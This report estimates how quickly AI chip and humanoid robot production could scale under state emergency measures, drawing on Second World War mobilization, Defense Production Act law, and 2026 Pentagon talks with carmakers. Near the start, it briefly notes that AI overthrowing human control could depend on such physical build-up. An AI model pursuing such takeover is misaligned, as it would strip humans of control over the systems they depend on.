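# How fast AI chip and robot production can grow under state urgency, and how to verify it

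## What is being measured, and what state urgency changes

AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models, and robots are machines that could let those models do physical work. A company can copy software in seconds, but every chip and robot has to be made in a factory that needs machines and parts from other factories. Forecasters of advanced AI therefore have to ask how many chips and robots a country could have after one, three and five years if AI made them vital to the state and the government treated their production as an emergency. In this report, "state urgency" means such emergency treatment, in which a government uses orders, money, priority for materials or outright compulsion to increase the output of one good.

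Published estimates of how fast robot production could grow differ widely. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd starts from the car industry's output of about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each. If converted car factories could turn half that mass into 80 kg robots, they would make something like a billion robots a year, and Todd thinks this might take under five years. Denain and Rivière (2026) look at factories and parts instead in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They find 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible three years after a surge in demand. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a robot build-up as part of a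 race between the United States and China.

Some of this spread comes from different assumptions about who runs the factories. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and engineers throughout. Todd does the same in the car-factory calculation, but guesses that help from a superintelligence could make the build-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the past. The research group Forethought assumes cheap and abundant AI labor from the start, and estimates that the first doubling of the world's robots would take about a year.

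Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also gives the main reasons the speed of the build-up matters. If it is fast, a country that leads in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone else. Many of the ways AI might overthrow human control depend on new physical infrastructure, so a fast build-up would also bring that danger closer. And more industry means more energy and chips, which would speed up AI progress.

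### Capacity, output, shipments and stock

In a press release about "how many robots" a plant accounts for, the owner could truthfully use any of four numbers. Capacity is what the plant could make in a year, output is what it did make, shipments are what left the factory, and installed stock is what is in place and working on a given date. Suppose a plant has a capacity of 10,000 robots a year. In its first year it makes 4,000, because the line is new and often stops. It ships 3,500 and holds 500 for testing. On December 31 its customers have 3,000 at work, and the other 500 shipped are in crates or have broken down.

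The gap between capacity and output can be much wider than that. The American robot maker Agility has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year for its RoboFab factory, while Denain and Rivière put the factory's current production at 150 to 500. Output and shipments are usually closer, and writers often treat them as the same number. Epoch AI's study of the Chinese chip designer Huawei, for example, compares the 800,000 AI chips Huawei produced in 2025 with the 4.5 million Nvidia sold. Mixing the two measures makes little difference while buyers are queuing for every chip, but it would matter more if a state were stockpiling.

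For most purposes a government wants a large stock in use, since chips sitting in a warehouse do no computing. The ratio of stock to output depends on how fast output is growing. Todd assumes that a robot lasts three years. On that assumption, if output is flat, the stock settles at three times a year's production. If output doubles every year, the stock is only 1.75 times the latest year's production, and if output quadruples every year, it is about 1.3 times. In a fast build-up, most of a country's stock is therefore less than a year old, and a delay of a few months reduces the stock by a large share.

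The same distinction matters when comparing forecasts. Forethought's doubling times are for the number of robots in existence (the last doubling took six years), whereas Denain and Rivière's are for annual production.

### Growth rates

Three quantities describe the speed of a build-up:

- Annual multiplier: m = this year's output ÷ last year's output. At 2.0, output has doubled.
- Doubling time in months: D = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln m, or about 8.32 ÷ ln m.
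- Acceleration factor: a = m after a shock ÷ m before it.

Denain and Rivière estimate, for example, that manufacturers built about 81,000 quadrupeds, the dog-like robots that firms use for inspection and security, in 2025. They estimate that production was doubling every 10 months, which is an annual multiplier of 2^(12/10), or 2.30. In the past emergencies that they consider most comparable, the acceleration factor was between about 1.4 and 2.2. The low figure raises the annual multiplier to 3.22 and cuts the doubling time to 7.1 months. The high figure raises the multiplier to 5.05 and cuts the doubling time to 5.1 months.

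The acceleration factor applies to the annual growth multiplier, so a factor of 2 adds exactly one doubling a year, whatever the starting rate. An industry with flat output would start doubling every year. Output of robotic arms, which now doubles about every eight years, would double in under 11 months. This is a reason for some caution when applying one industry's factor to another, since the same factor adds as many doublings a year to a huge, established industry as to a tiny new one.

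Todd's answer, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years, requires production to grow tenfold every year, doubling every 3.6 months. By Denain and Rivière's figures, American fighter aircraft production in the Second World War grew only 2.8-fold a year. Todd notes that at one doubling a year, the increase would take 17 years. Nearly all of the speed has to come from the converted car plants.

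Annualized rates, which scale output at a given moment up to a full year, can also mislead. Forecasts often use them for the end of a period. If production doubles smoothly over a year, that year's total output is only about 72% of the annualized rate on December 31.

### What an AI chip is

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a foundry prints many copies of a circuit, layer by layer. The wafer is then cut into logic dies, which do the arithmetic. A single die can cover only about 850 mm². Defects fall evenly across the wafer, so the yield (the share of dies that work) drops exponentially as the die grows. A process that gets 80% good dies at 400 mm² would get about 64% at 800 mm². High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, sits next to the logic and feeds it data. Both rest on an interposer, a base with very dense wiring. Advanced packaging joins these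 parts, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Nvidia's Blackwell chip holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, so a packaging failure can waste a lot of finished silicon. The packaged chips then go into servers, and one of Nvidia's racks links 72 chips.

AI chips differ so much in performance that a count of units can mislead. The usual remedy is to convert the count to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would have the same rated performance. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026 and counts them as 23 million H100e, or nearly four per chip. Rated performance leaves out memory and software, which also affect how much work a chip does.

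### What a humanoid robot consists of

A humanoid robot consists mostly of joints. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for torque. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers per robot. Their bill of materials, for a fairly simple design, has six planetary gearboxes for joints that bear weight, such as the thighs, and four cycloidal gearboxes, a type common in elbows. Their supply figures imply about a dozen strain wave gears as well, which are compact enough for wrists and fingers. Precision screws convert a motor's rotation into linear motion. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, torque sensors measure the load on it, and cameras capture the surroundings. An onboard computer turns the sensor readings into movements, and a battery powers the whole system. Todd puts the power draw of Tesla's Optimus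 at about 0.3 kW, or 2.4 kWh over an eight-hour shift.

The number of humanoids built is an inconsistent measure of production because the number of parts in their hands varies by design. The current Optimus has around 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if most makers adopted a similar design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. The parts list also shows a weakness in Todd's estimate. A robot weighs about a nineteenth as much as a car but contains 22 precision gearboxes, far more than a car does. The estimate accounts for that difference only through its 50% conversion efficiency, which is assumed without any supporting measurement.

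### What a government can speed up

Governments have six main levers, and each acts on a different wait.

| Lever | What it shortens | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed orders | The firm's wait for customers before it dares to expand | Building and equipping the plant |
| Public finance of plant | The search for capital; many plants can start at once | Delivery of the machines that go inside |
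| Priority for materials | The favored buyer's place in the queue for parts | The total supply of those parts |
| Bans on civilian production | The search for buildings, workers and suppliers | Retooling, and parts the old product never used |
| Waived permits | The months before construction starts | Construction and setting up the line |
| Export bans | The wait of domestic buyers behind foreign ones | Total output |

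How much time an emergency measure saves depends on the country. Denain and Rivière estimate that a determined builder in China can build a new robot factory in 6 to 9 months, while building on an empty site takes two years or more in most Western countries. Retooling an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Banning civilian car production, which would free car plants for retooling, would therefore save an American program more than a year but a Chinese one very little. These build times also mean that production growth in the first year depends mainly on existing plants.

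States can also use export bans to slow a rival's build-up. American controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit Huawei's production, and Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own replacement for the most advanced of those machines until after 2030.

As that case suggests, the lead time for machines is the first thing that urgency cannot easily shorten. A priority order can move one factory ahead of another in a toolmaker's queue, but the toolmaker still needs its own machines and skilled workers to build more tools. If the toolmaker is abroad, the order may not bind it.

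The other is process learning, in which workers and engineers find out how to run a line by running it. In many industries, costs fall by 5% to 40% each time production doubles, and Todd takes 20% as a middle figure. Money helps only indirectly, by paying for many early units that are expensive or bad. Even with massive government capital, the wartime United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

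### The law in the United States and China

In the United States the main instrument is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its two main parts. Title I lets the president require firms to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, provided that the material needed is scarce, critical and otherwise obtainable only by causing real hardship for civilian buyers. Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. For the last three, spending more than $50 million on a single industrial shortfall ordinarily takes an act of Congress, and $50 million is a small part of what a chip plant costs. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA work since fiscal year 2020, of which $10 billion was for the pandemic. The Defense Department has asked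 for $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone.

The Act once also covered wages, labor disputes and consumer credit, but Congress has let those powers expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government has not recently used the Act for chips or robots. President Trump invoked it for munitions on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that $1 billion in funding under the Act has been going to coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline.

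The DPA also has an expiry date that a forecaster should check. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a later extension to September 30, 2026. The August draft of a stopgap spending law, in Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11. Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) reports that the president signed the stopgap on September 2. The Energy Department was still making DPA awards in October, which is consistent with the December date. Although the country is short of munitions, the final text in the Congressional Record (2026) also forbids the Defense Department to use the stopgap's money to raise production rates above those of fiscal 2026. A pending House bill would renew the Act until 2031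 but confine Title I to declared emergencies.

China relies more on industrial plans and state funds than on a single emergency statute. Made in China 2025, a plan from 2015, named integrated circuits and robots as priorities, and in 2023 the industry ministry called for mass production of humanoids by 2025. The best-known source of capital for chips is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", whose third phase began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan. Local governments also provide land and money. These programs operate in ordinary times, so an outsider will find it harder to tell when an emergency effort began in China than in the United States, where the president usually has to sign a finding first.

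## How fast output rose in past emergencies

Between July 1940 and July 1945, American factories made 296,429 aircraft and 88,410 tanks. No car company had made military equipment before 1939, yet car companies ran the plants that built more than half of those tanks. Any forecast in which car plants make robots relies on this episode. Wanek (2026) reconstructs it in *Arsenal in Transition*, written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense research institute in Washington. The measured speed of the build-up depends a good deal on the starting date. Production peaked less than two years after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but about three and a half years after the government began to prepare in earnest.

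### The sequence, 1938 to 1945

In the late 1930s the US Army's six arsenals could make about a tenth of the equipment a force of a million men would need. In 1938 Congress passed the Educational Orders Act, which let the armed services pay firms to learn how to make a weapon before anyone needed it in large numbers. A firm with such an order reviewed the design, proposed changes to suit mass production, and tested its methods. Winchester estimated that its order let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner.

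In November 1939, two months after Germany invaded Poland, Congress allowed countries at war to buy American arms if they paid cash. British purchases reached $2.7 billion by the end of 1940, but few American companies added much capacity in response.

The German attack on France and the Low Countries in May 1940 changed that. President Roosevelt asked for 25,000 aircraft and for equipment for an army of two million. An advisory commission of business executives then started a $9 billion expansion that involved 531 manufacturers. In August 1940 the government founded the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), which paid for factories and machine tools (the machines that cut and shape metal parts) that private firms would operate. Defense spending rose from $3.6 billion in 1940 to $17.8 billion in 1941, and machine tools soon ran short.

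US carmakers kept making passenger cars until early 1942. They sold 3.8 million in 1941, up from 2 million in 1938. The government ordered a 43% cut in production starting in August 1941. In January 1942, at its first meeting, the new War Production Board (WPB) ordered production to end once firms had filled that month's quotas. The industry's defense work grew by 46% in the next two months, and by July about 95% of the industry was doing war work. National arms output grew modestly in the first half of 1942 and very fast in the second. Mobilization of the whole economy peaked in November 1943, according to economic historian Alexander Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025).

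Yearly tank output, from Wanek, shows how uneven the growth was:

| Year | Tanks built | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 331 | |
| 1941 | 4,052 | 12.2 |
| 1942 | 24,997 | 6.2 |
| 1943 | 29,497 | 1.2 |

Factories built the other 29,500 or so in 1944 and 1945. The average annual multiplier from 1940 to 1943 is 4.47, the same figure Denain and Rivière give for American tanks after the shock. Output didn't grow at close to that rate in any single year. The first jump is huge mainly because the base was only 331 tanks.

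The small increase in tank output in 1943 is a poor measure of how many tanks the factories could have made. By that year 16 plants had a combined capacity of 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at around 4,000. The Army had cut its requirements, and four of the plants closed before the end of the year. At full capacity the 16 plants would have made about 92,000 tanks a year, or 3.7 times the output of 1942, though the country might not have had enough steel. In January 1942 Roosevelt had called for 45,000 tanks that year, and industry delivered 56% of that, partly because materials ran short and partly because the Army decided it needed fewer.

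American aircraft production rose sharply after Pearl Harbor. Field notes that by the time of the attack, factories had completed only one in twelve of the 300,000 or more aircraft they built in 1940–1945. That works out to about 25,000 aircraft in the first 23 months, or 1,100 a month, and then an average of about 6,200 a month until the war ended. The later aircraft were also bigger and more expensive, so the count understates the increase in output.

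### One plant from decision to volume

The Detroit Tank Arsenal is a good case for timing how quickly production can start, since its builders began with an empty site and a product that no one had ever mass-produced. Between 1920 and 1935 the Army had built 35 tanks, all with hand tools and to different designs. In 1940 it first asked locomotive makers to build tanks. William Knudsen, a former General Motors president who was managing production for Roosevelt, thought these firms were used to making a few specialized machines at a time, so he persuaded Chrysler to take a contract as well.

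Construction of Chrysler's tank plant took seven months, from September 1940 to April 1941. The plant was fully operational in early 1942, at least 16 months after construction began and about 20 months after the German offensive that had alarmed the Army. Installing the machines and learning to use them therefore took longer than constructing the building. Chrysler needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures to begin making its first model, the M3. It had barely started production when the Army declared the M3 obsolete and replaced it with the M4 Sherman.

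### What held the car industry back

Wanek attributes the slow start to weak government authority, missing plant and tools, and designs that kept changing.

Until 1942 no agency could make a company convert. Carmakers had just come out of the Great Depression, and their sales were recovering. Defense work would require tools, training and factories they would have little use for afterwards, and the government might stop buying. In April 1941 Knudsen talked them into a voluntary 20% cut in production, starting in August. He measured the cut against record production over the previous 12 months, so it would hardly have affected sales. A rival agency then announced a mandatory 50% cut without consulting Knudsen's staff, and the two sides settled on 43%. Before the cut took effect, carmakers hurried to build as many cars as they could, and steel companies hurried to supply them.

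The delay reduced tank output more than a year later. Nine-tenths of a tank's components used high-grade alloy steel, and the car industry had been a large buyer of steel and nickel. In November 1942 a shortage of steel tracks held up more than 10,000 tanks.

The armed services also had trouble with priority orders. Chrysler had an early place in line for machine tools, but its president, K. T. Keller, later recalled that the value of its priorities "melted away like snow on a hot day". A high rating helps only while most other buyers have a lower one, and the Navy and the Air Corps had higher priority for machine tools than the Army department that bought tanks. In 1943 the WPB switched to the Controlled Materials Plan, which allotted each service a definite quantity of scarce materials, matched to what the country could supply. The services then divided their shares among their contractors.

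Machine tools were the hardest physical constraint. About 200 firms, averaging fewer than 100 employees each, made most of the tools that American industry used. When orders surged, delivery times rose to between 6 and 12 months. The toolmakers were afraid to expand because idle capacity after the emergency could bankrupt them. Buyers added to the delays by ordering tools only after they had settled the main contract, and some kept idle tools that other plants needed. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for its engine plant in Chicago and had only three-quarters of them by late 1943, two years into the war.

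Toolmakers feared bankruptcy, so the DPC took on the risk itself. It ordered tools before any contractor had asked for them and kept them in a pool, from which it could supply a plant at once. Its first large purchase, in May 1941, was for $235 million, and its orders reached $1.36 billion in 1942. The spending shortened the wait for tools because the DPC ordered them earlier, though they took as long to make as before.

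Design changes also disrupted production. At Ford, 372 changes to the initial design of the B-24 bomber took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. A change to the nose turret in 1943 took about 260,000 hours more. Ford eventually built the bombers in blocks, finishing a set number to the old design while it prepared the line for the new one. The Army paid for much of this disruption. When no one could predict a contract's costs, it often agreed to reimburse them in full and add a fixed fee. This may have encouraged waste, but it meant that firms did not stop to haggle over each change.

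Carmakers were better prepared for design changes than most manufacturers because they brought out new models every year. Robot makers would probably also need to be good at handling design changes. If a humanoid's hand changes as much between versions as a bomber's turret did, output could stall during an emergency.

### How much of the conversion was new plant

According to contract data for the whole industry, by October 1941 car companies had scheduled 62% of their defense work for new factories that the government had paid for, and only 38% for converted car plants. The popular picture of a car line switching from sedans to tanks within a few weeks is closer to what happened with jeeps and trucks, which resemble cars.

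Tanks depended even more on new buildings. Two new plants, the Detroit Tank Arsenal and one run by General Motors' Fisher Body division, built 35,371 tanks, which was 40% of all American tanks and three-quarters of those built in plants that car companies managed. For these tanks, the car industry mostly contributed its engineers, managers and suppliers rather than its buildings. By July 1943, more than 22,000 companies in 43 states were working on the industry's defense contracts, many of them small firms that made components.

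The 62% figure is an imperfect guide to what was physically possible, because it describes plans made while the companies were still allowed to sell cars and had reason to protect their lines. Estimates of how much of the industry's capacity could switch ranged from 15% to 50%, with the industry's own at the low end. A Senate committee later noted that carmakers changed their minds about how much could switch only after the government had made passenger cars impossible to build. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, told the committee that the companies' early data had been inaccurate and that more of the industry could have converted.

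Field's figures for all of manufacturing, which do not depend on the carmakers' claims, also point to new plant. Field estimates that government-owned factories and equipment equalled 8% of the privately owned stock in 1941, 27% in 1942, 41% in 1943 and 50% in 1944.

A humanoid robot is small and light, so its assembly line would not need the reinforced factory or vast hall that a tank line did. The buildings would probably be easier to convert than they were in 1941. But a plant that stamps body panels would still lack the machines to cut precision gears.

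### Synthetic rubber

The United States had no large civilian synthetic rubber industry to convert when the war cut off most of its natural rubber. Denain and Rivière estimate that synthetic rubber output, which had been flat, then grew 4.65-fold a year, doubling every 5.4 months. Tank output grew at nearly the same average rate, although tank makers could draw on the largest car industry in the world. Output of both started close to zero, which may explain more of the growth than whether there were plants to convert.

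The new synthetic rubber industry relied on existing chemistry. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, recalls that a small American company had made a tire from neoprene, another synthetic rubber, as early as 1934. For mass production, the government's advisers, the Baruch Committee, instead chose styrene-butadiene, which chemists at the German firm I.G. Farben had developed in the late 1920s. Standard Oil of New Jersey already held a license. The program therefore spent its four years building plants for a material with more than a decade of research behind it. A robot program that still lacked a good hand or a reliable actuator would have to develop one first.

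### Idle capacity and the early start

Some historians doubt that we can learn much about a modern economy from the 1940s. The United States began with spare workers, floor space and materials. Unemployment was still 10.9% in May 1940, and by August 1945 it was 1.5%. Before the war, the War Department surveyed 25,000 private plants and found about 10,000 that it could use. Field describes 1942 as the year the economy went from surplus to shortage. A country that starts near full employment would face those shortages from the start.

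This is a serious objection to using the war as a model for mobilizing an entire economy, but it has less force against a program for one or two products. In 1944 about 40% of American manufacturing went into munitions, and a program for robots or chips could be very large while taking a far smaller share. It would compete for a narrower set of resources, such as toolmakers, gear grinders and experienced production engineers, and these may have no spare capacity in any decade. Machine tools ran short in 1940 even though a tenth of the workforce was still unemployed.

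Another objection is that the surge after Pearl Harbor was only the result of earlier preparation. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* dates the start of the crash mobilization to 1934 and its acceleration to 1940. For the Army, at least, 1934 seems too early, since the War Department's appropriations fell to a new low that year. Wanek dates the first broad steps to 1938.

On the other hand, very little of the war effort had taken place by December 1941. By Field's count, real defense spending up to then was barely 5% of the total from 1940 to the end of the war. Consumers faced almost no rationing, and most of the agencies that later ran the war economy did not exist yet. Both observations can be true because factories take a long time to plan and equip, and need relatively little money during that time. When Pearl Harbor was attacked, the DPC was 16 months old and the Detroit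 Tank Arsenal had been standing for eight months.

Forecasts based on this program should therefore measure time from May 1940. A state that recognizes the importance of robots tomorrow will be in the position the United States was in then, without the half-finished plants it had by December 1941. The United States built hundreds of tanks in 1940, thousands in 1941, and only in 1942 the tens of thousands for which people remember the program.

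### Did mobilization make factories less productive?

Field argues that productivity in manufacturing fell during the war. The economist Robert Gordon, by contrast, called the war "perhaps the most important contributor" to decades of rapid productivity growth in the United States, in a passage quoted in Nintil's *Was World War II good for growth*.

The measure is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labor and capital. Field weights labor at 0.7 and capital at 0.3:

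TFP growth = output growth − 0.7 × labor growth − 0.3 × capital growth

US manufacturing productivity fell 1.40% a year from 1941 to 1948, after rising 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941. Field prefers the 1941–1948 period because it starts and ends in peacetime years, so the comparison does not require pricing military goods such as bombers. The decline looks steeper during the war. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, puts it at 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945.

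The explanation is mostly that factories changed products. Field imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. The plant stops making B-24s, replaces its special tools, and starts on B-29s at a much higher unit cost. Cost then falls with practice, as it had for the B-24. Costs would be falling at nearly every moment, yet the plant might end the war no more efficient than it began. Rockoff recounts a similar case from peacetime, when Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A cut production from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. Mobilization put much of American manufacturing through such a switch at once, and shortages and hoarding then interrupted production further. In Field's account, reproduced in The Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), learning raised productivity between 1942 and 1943, but by less than it had fallen the year before,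 and further product changes lowered it again in 1944.

Gordon remains unconvinced, and the wartime figures are open to dispute. Only the government bought heavy bombers, so no market price showed how much better a B-29 was than a B-24. The B-29 cost about three times as much. If it was also three times as useful, bomber prices had not risen, and real output and productivity were much higher than if most of the extra cost was inflation. Officials in the 1940s assumed that munitions prices were flat. This problem barely affects the comparison of 1941 with 1948, so that part of Field's case is more convincing.

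*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) provides direct evidence of learning inside the plants. It uses archival records of aircraft production to compare lines as military strategy shifted demand from one type of aircraft to another. Larger orders raised productivity on the line, mostly in plants that were already short of capacity. Those plants improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. This is consistent with Field, since a line can improve steadily while the economy loses more each time it scraps one line for another.

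The wartime shipyards, which economists long cited as the classic case of learning by doing, are a less certain example. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* examines records from Calship, one of the largest yards to build the standard Liberty cargo ships. Much of the yard's rise in output per worker coincided with more equipment per worker and lower quality, measured by a ship's chance of developing dangerous fractures. A forecaster who attributes the whole rise to learning will overestimate how much practice alone can increase output.

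Output still grew quickly. By Field's account, output per worker was roughly the same in 1948 as in 1941, so nearly all of the fall in TFP comes from capital, which grew by 6.75% a year. The government bought many machines, and much of that equipment soon had no product to make. A state in an emergency may reasonably accept that. But it weakens any forecast that applies the tank or aircraft multipliers and assumes that unit costs will automatically fall too. Rockoff draws a more hopeful conclusion from Field's work, which is that if the conversion took hard work and a lot of money rather than a miracle, a country could do it again. Real consumption was also higher in every year of the war than in 1940, although workers left idle by the Depression must have helped with that.

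### Shells, drones and ventilators since 2020

Recent emergencies have produced much slower growth, with one partial exception. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and Europe tried to expand their output of artillery shells, which had been about flat. Denain and Rivière estimate that combined production then grew 1.7-fold a year, doubling about every 16 months, for a product far simpler than a robot. Governments paid for more shells but did not shut down civilian industries to get them. Shells were also among the goods that conversion helped least in the 1940s because, as Wanek notes, munitions mostly needed their own plants.

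Production of air defense missiles is growing even more slowly. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced an agreement with the Pentagon to raise its annual capacity for Patriot interceptors from about 600 to 2,000 over seven years. If the increase takes the full seven years, capacity will grow 1.19-fold a year and double about every four years. The 2,000 figure is a target for capacity, not actual output.

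Ukraine's drones are the exception. Production of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, began in artisan workshops and passed 2 million a year. Makers could add capacity by opening another workshop instead of waiting for a large plant. Denain and Rivière's growth rate for world FPV production after the shock is only 1.32-fold a year, which is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's experience, since four years at that rate would only triple output. Perhaps the series includes many drones that had little to do with the war. Opening more workshops would work poorly for humanoids, because a workshop can assemble a drone from light, cheap parts but cannot easily make precision gearboxes.

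In response to the 2020 pandemic, Ford and General Motors briefly worked with medical suppliers to produce ventilators, according to AutoGuide's *U.S. Government Allegedly Asks Automakers To Build Weapons, Not Cars*. The carmakers didn't have to invent a medical device, so they could focus on making more of one that another firm already understood.

### The Pentagon turns to carmakers in 2026

The American government is now trying a version of this for weapons. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that senior defense officials had talked to executives at General Motors, Ford and other manufacturers about making weapons and military supplies. According to Reuters' *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports* (2026), the talks began before the war with Iran, and officials asked whether the companies could shift to defense work quickly. Fox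 Business' *Trump administration taps automakers to boost weapons production in WWII-style push* reports that they also asked what stood in the way, including contract requirements and the bidding process.

The first public result came on June 16, when General Motors' defense subsidiary and Lockheed Martin signed a memorandum of understanding. The Pentagon had done some of the initial work of bringing the companies together. GM (2026) described the agreement as a plan to "explore opportunities". Lockheed hopes it will help triple production of its Patriot interceptors and quadruple production of its THAAD interceptors, both of which shoot down missiles. Executives from the two companies said it was "too early" to name the products that would benefit most, and declined to say how much money is involved (Breaking Defense, *Lockheed, GM announce partnership to bolster production for munitions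 and more*, 2026). General Motors has since supplied housing components for Patriot missiles.

By November the talks had moved on to drones. Under the proposed deals, carmakers and other manufacturers would supply drone companies with actuators, engines, sensors and lidar, a laser device for measuring distance. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon eyes automotive giants to expand US military drone production* reports that General Motors is considering making drone motors and that officials have met leaders of the Canadian parts maker Magna. As of November 24 the parties had not completed any deal. The talks are relevant to robot production because humanoids also need motors, actuators and sensors, and a carmaker that learned to mass-produce them for drones would have a head start.

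The carmakers are hesitating much as they did in 1940. They worry about low margins, the lack of guaranteed long-term demand, and what weapons work would do to their public image, according to *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones* (Chilton, 2026). To make the work more attractive, the Pentagon has combined the needs of several military branches into larger potential contracts, in a market that it thinks could reach $30 billion. It has not tried forbidding them to make cars, which is what finally moved the industry in 1942.

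Even willing companies might not be able to switch quickly. Manufacturing consultant Byron Winn explains why in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Why Automakers Can’t Easily Pivot to Weapons Production* (2026). Large manufacturers in the 1940s often controlled production from raw material to finished product, so they could redirect all of it. A modern carmaker buys from several layers of suppliers around the world and cannot reorganize them by retooling its own plant. In Winn's example, Ford could agree to build tanks and then be unable to get the parts. During the pandemic, a shortage of fairly simple semiconductors was enough to disrupt car production. Winn expects explosives, rocket motors, castings, forgings and precision-machined parts to run short first.

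Certification also takes time, and for precision weapons the government cannot safely waive much of it. The industrial workforce is smaller and more specialized than it was, and there is little spare capacity. Modern plants can use digital models to change a product or a production line faster, and 3D printing to speed up prototyping, but Winn doubts that flexibility within a factory will do much for the system around it. Army Recognition's *General Motors and Lockheed explore missile parts production* gives some support for this view, noting that missile output is often limited by the many small, low-volume suppliers of qualified parts rather than by final assembly. Skeptics have similar doubts about newer arms companies. Jerry McGinn, who directs a center on the industrial base at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that mass-producing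 a weapon is a different task from building one.

Some of these doubts may be overstated for a real emergency. Winn describes companies asking their suppliers for help in ordinary commercial conditions, but a government with wartime powers could order the suppliers to convert too, at least those on its own territory. Robots also wouldn't be subject to the rules for explosives or to much of the certification that missiles need. But manufacturers would still depend on foreign parts.

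Volkswagen is in talks with the Israeli arms company Rafael about retooling its car plant in Osnabrück, Germany, to make components for the Iron Dome missile defense system, according to Breaking Defense's *Are European automakers driving into the defense market?* (2026). Volkswagen had planned to end car production there in 2027. The building and workforce are already in place, but production could still take 12 to 18 months to begin, if the workers agree to make weapons, according to a Financial Times report cited by DW.

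## Turning past cases into a forecast

A forecaster can't simply copy a wartime growth rate onto robots, because the two industries start from different trends. A better approach is to ask how much an emergency changed an industry's existing growth rate, and to apply the same change to the rate at which robot production is growing now. Denain and Rivière do this for several kinds of robot. The procedure has five steps:

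1. Measure the new product's annual multiplier before the shock.
2. Choose past emergencies that resemble the expected one.
3. Work out the acceleration factor for each of them.
4. Multiply the new product's annual multiplier by the factor, and compound the result over the forecast period.
5. Subtract the wait before new factories open, when output can only follow the old trend.

Let P be the production rate when the shock hits, m the annual multiplier before it, a the acceleration factor, T the length of the forecast in years, and d the delay in years. Then:

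production rate after T years = P × m^T × a^(T − d)

Here P × m^T is what manufacturers would make without an emergency, and a^(T − d) is what the emergency adds. Computing the two separately helps because, when production is already growing fast, the trend can contribute more than the emergency.

### The six cases

The before and after rates below are Denain and Rivière's. Dividing one by the other gives the last column.

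| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.70 |

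Their working range runs from 1.4, for Soviet tanks, to 2.2, for American fighters. It excludes rubber, which is far above the range, and drones, which are below it.

### Humanoids at the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière suppose the shock hits at the end of 2027. They estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They doubt that trend will last, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. So they assume the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027, when production reaches about 200,000 a year.

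A nine-month doubling time is an annual multiplier of 2^(12/9), or 2.52. Three years is four doublings, so without an emergency, production would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. A factor of 1.4 raises the annual multiplier to 3.53 and production to 8.8 million. A factor of 2.2 raises them to 5.54 and 34 million. Denain and Rivière round this range to roughly 10 to 30 million.

Both ends of the range are annualized rates for the last day of 2030. Because output would be growing so fast, factories would build only about 5 to 16 million humanoids during 2030, and about 7 to 20 million in the three years after the shock.

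The next table changes one assumption at a time. All figures are millions of humanoids a year at the end of 2030.

| Assumption changed | Factor 1.4 | Factor 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 34 |
| Production at the shock is 100,000 a year | 4.4 | 17 |
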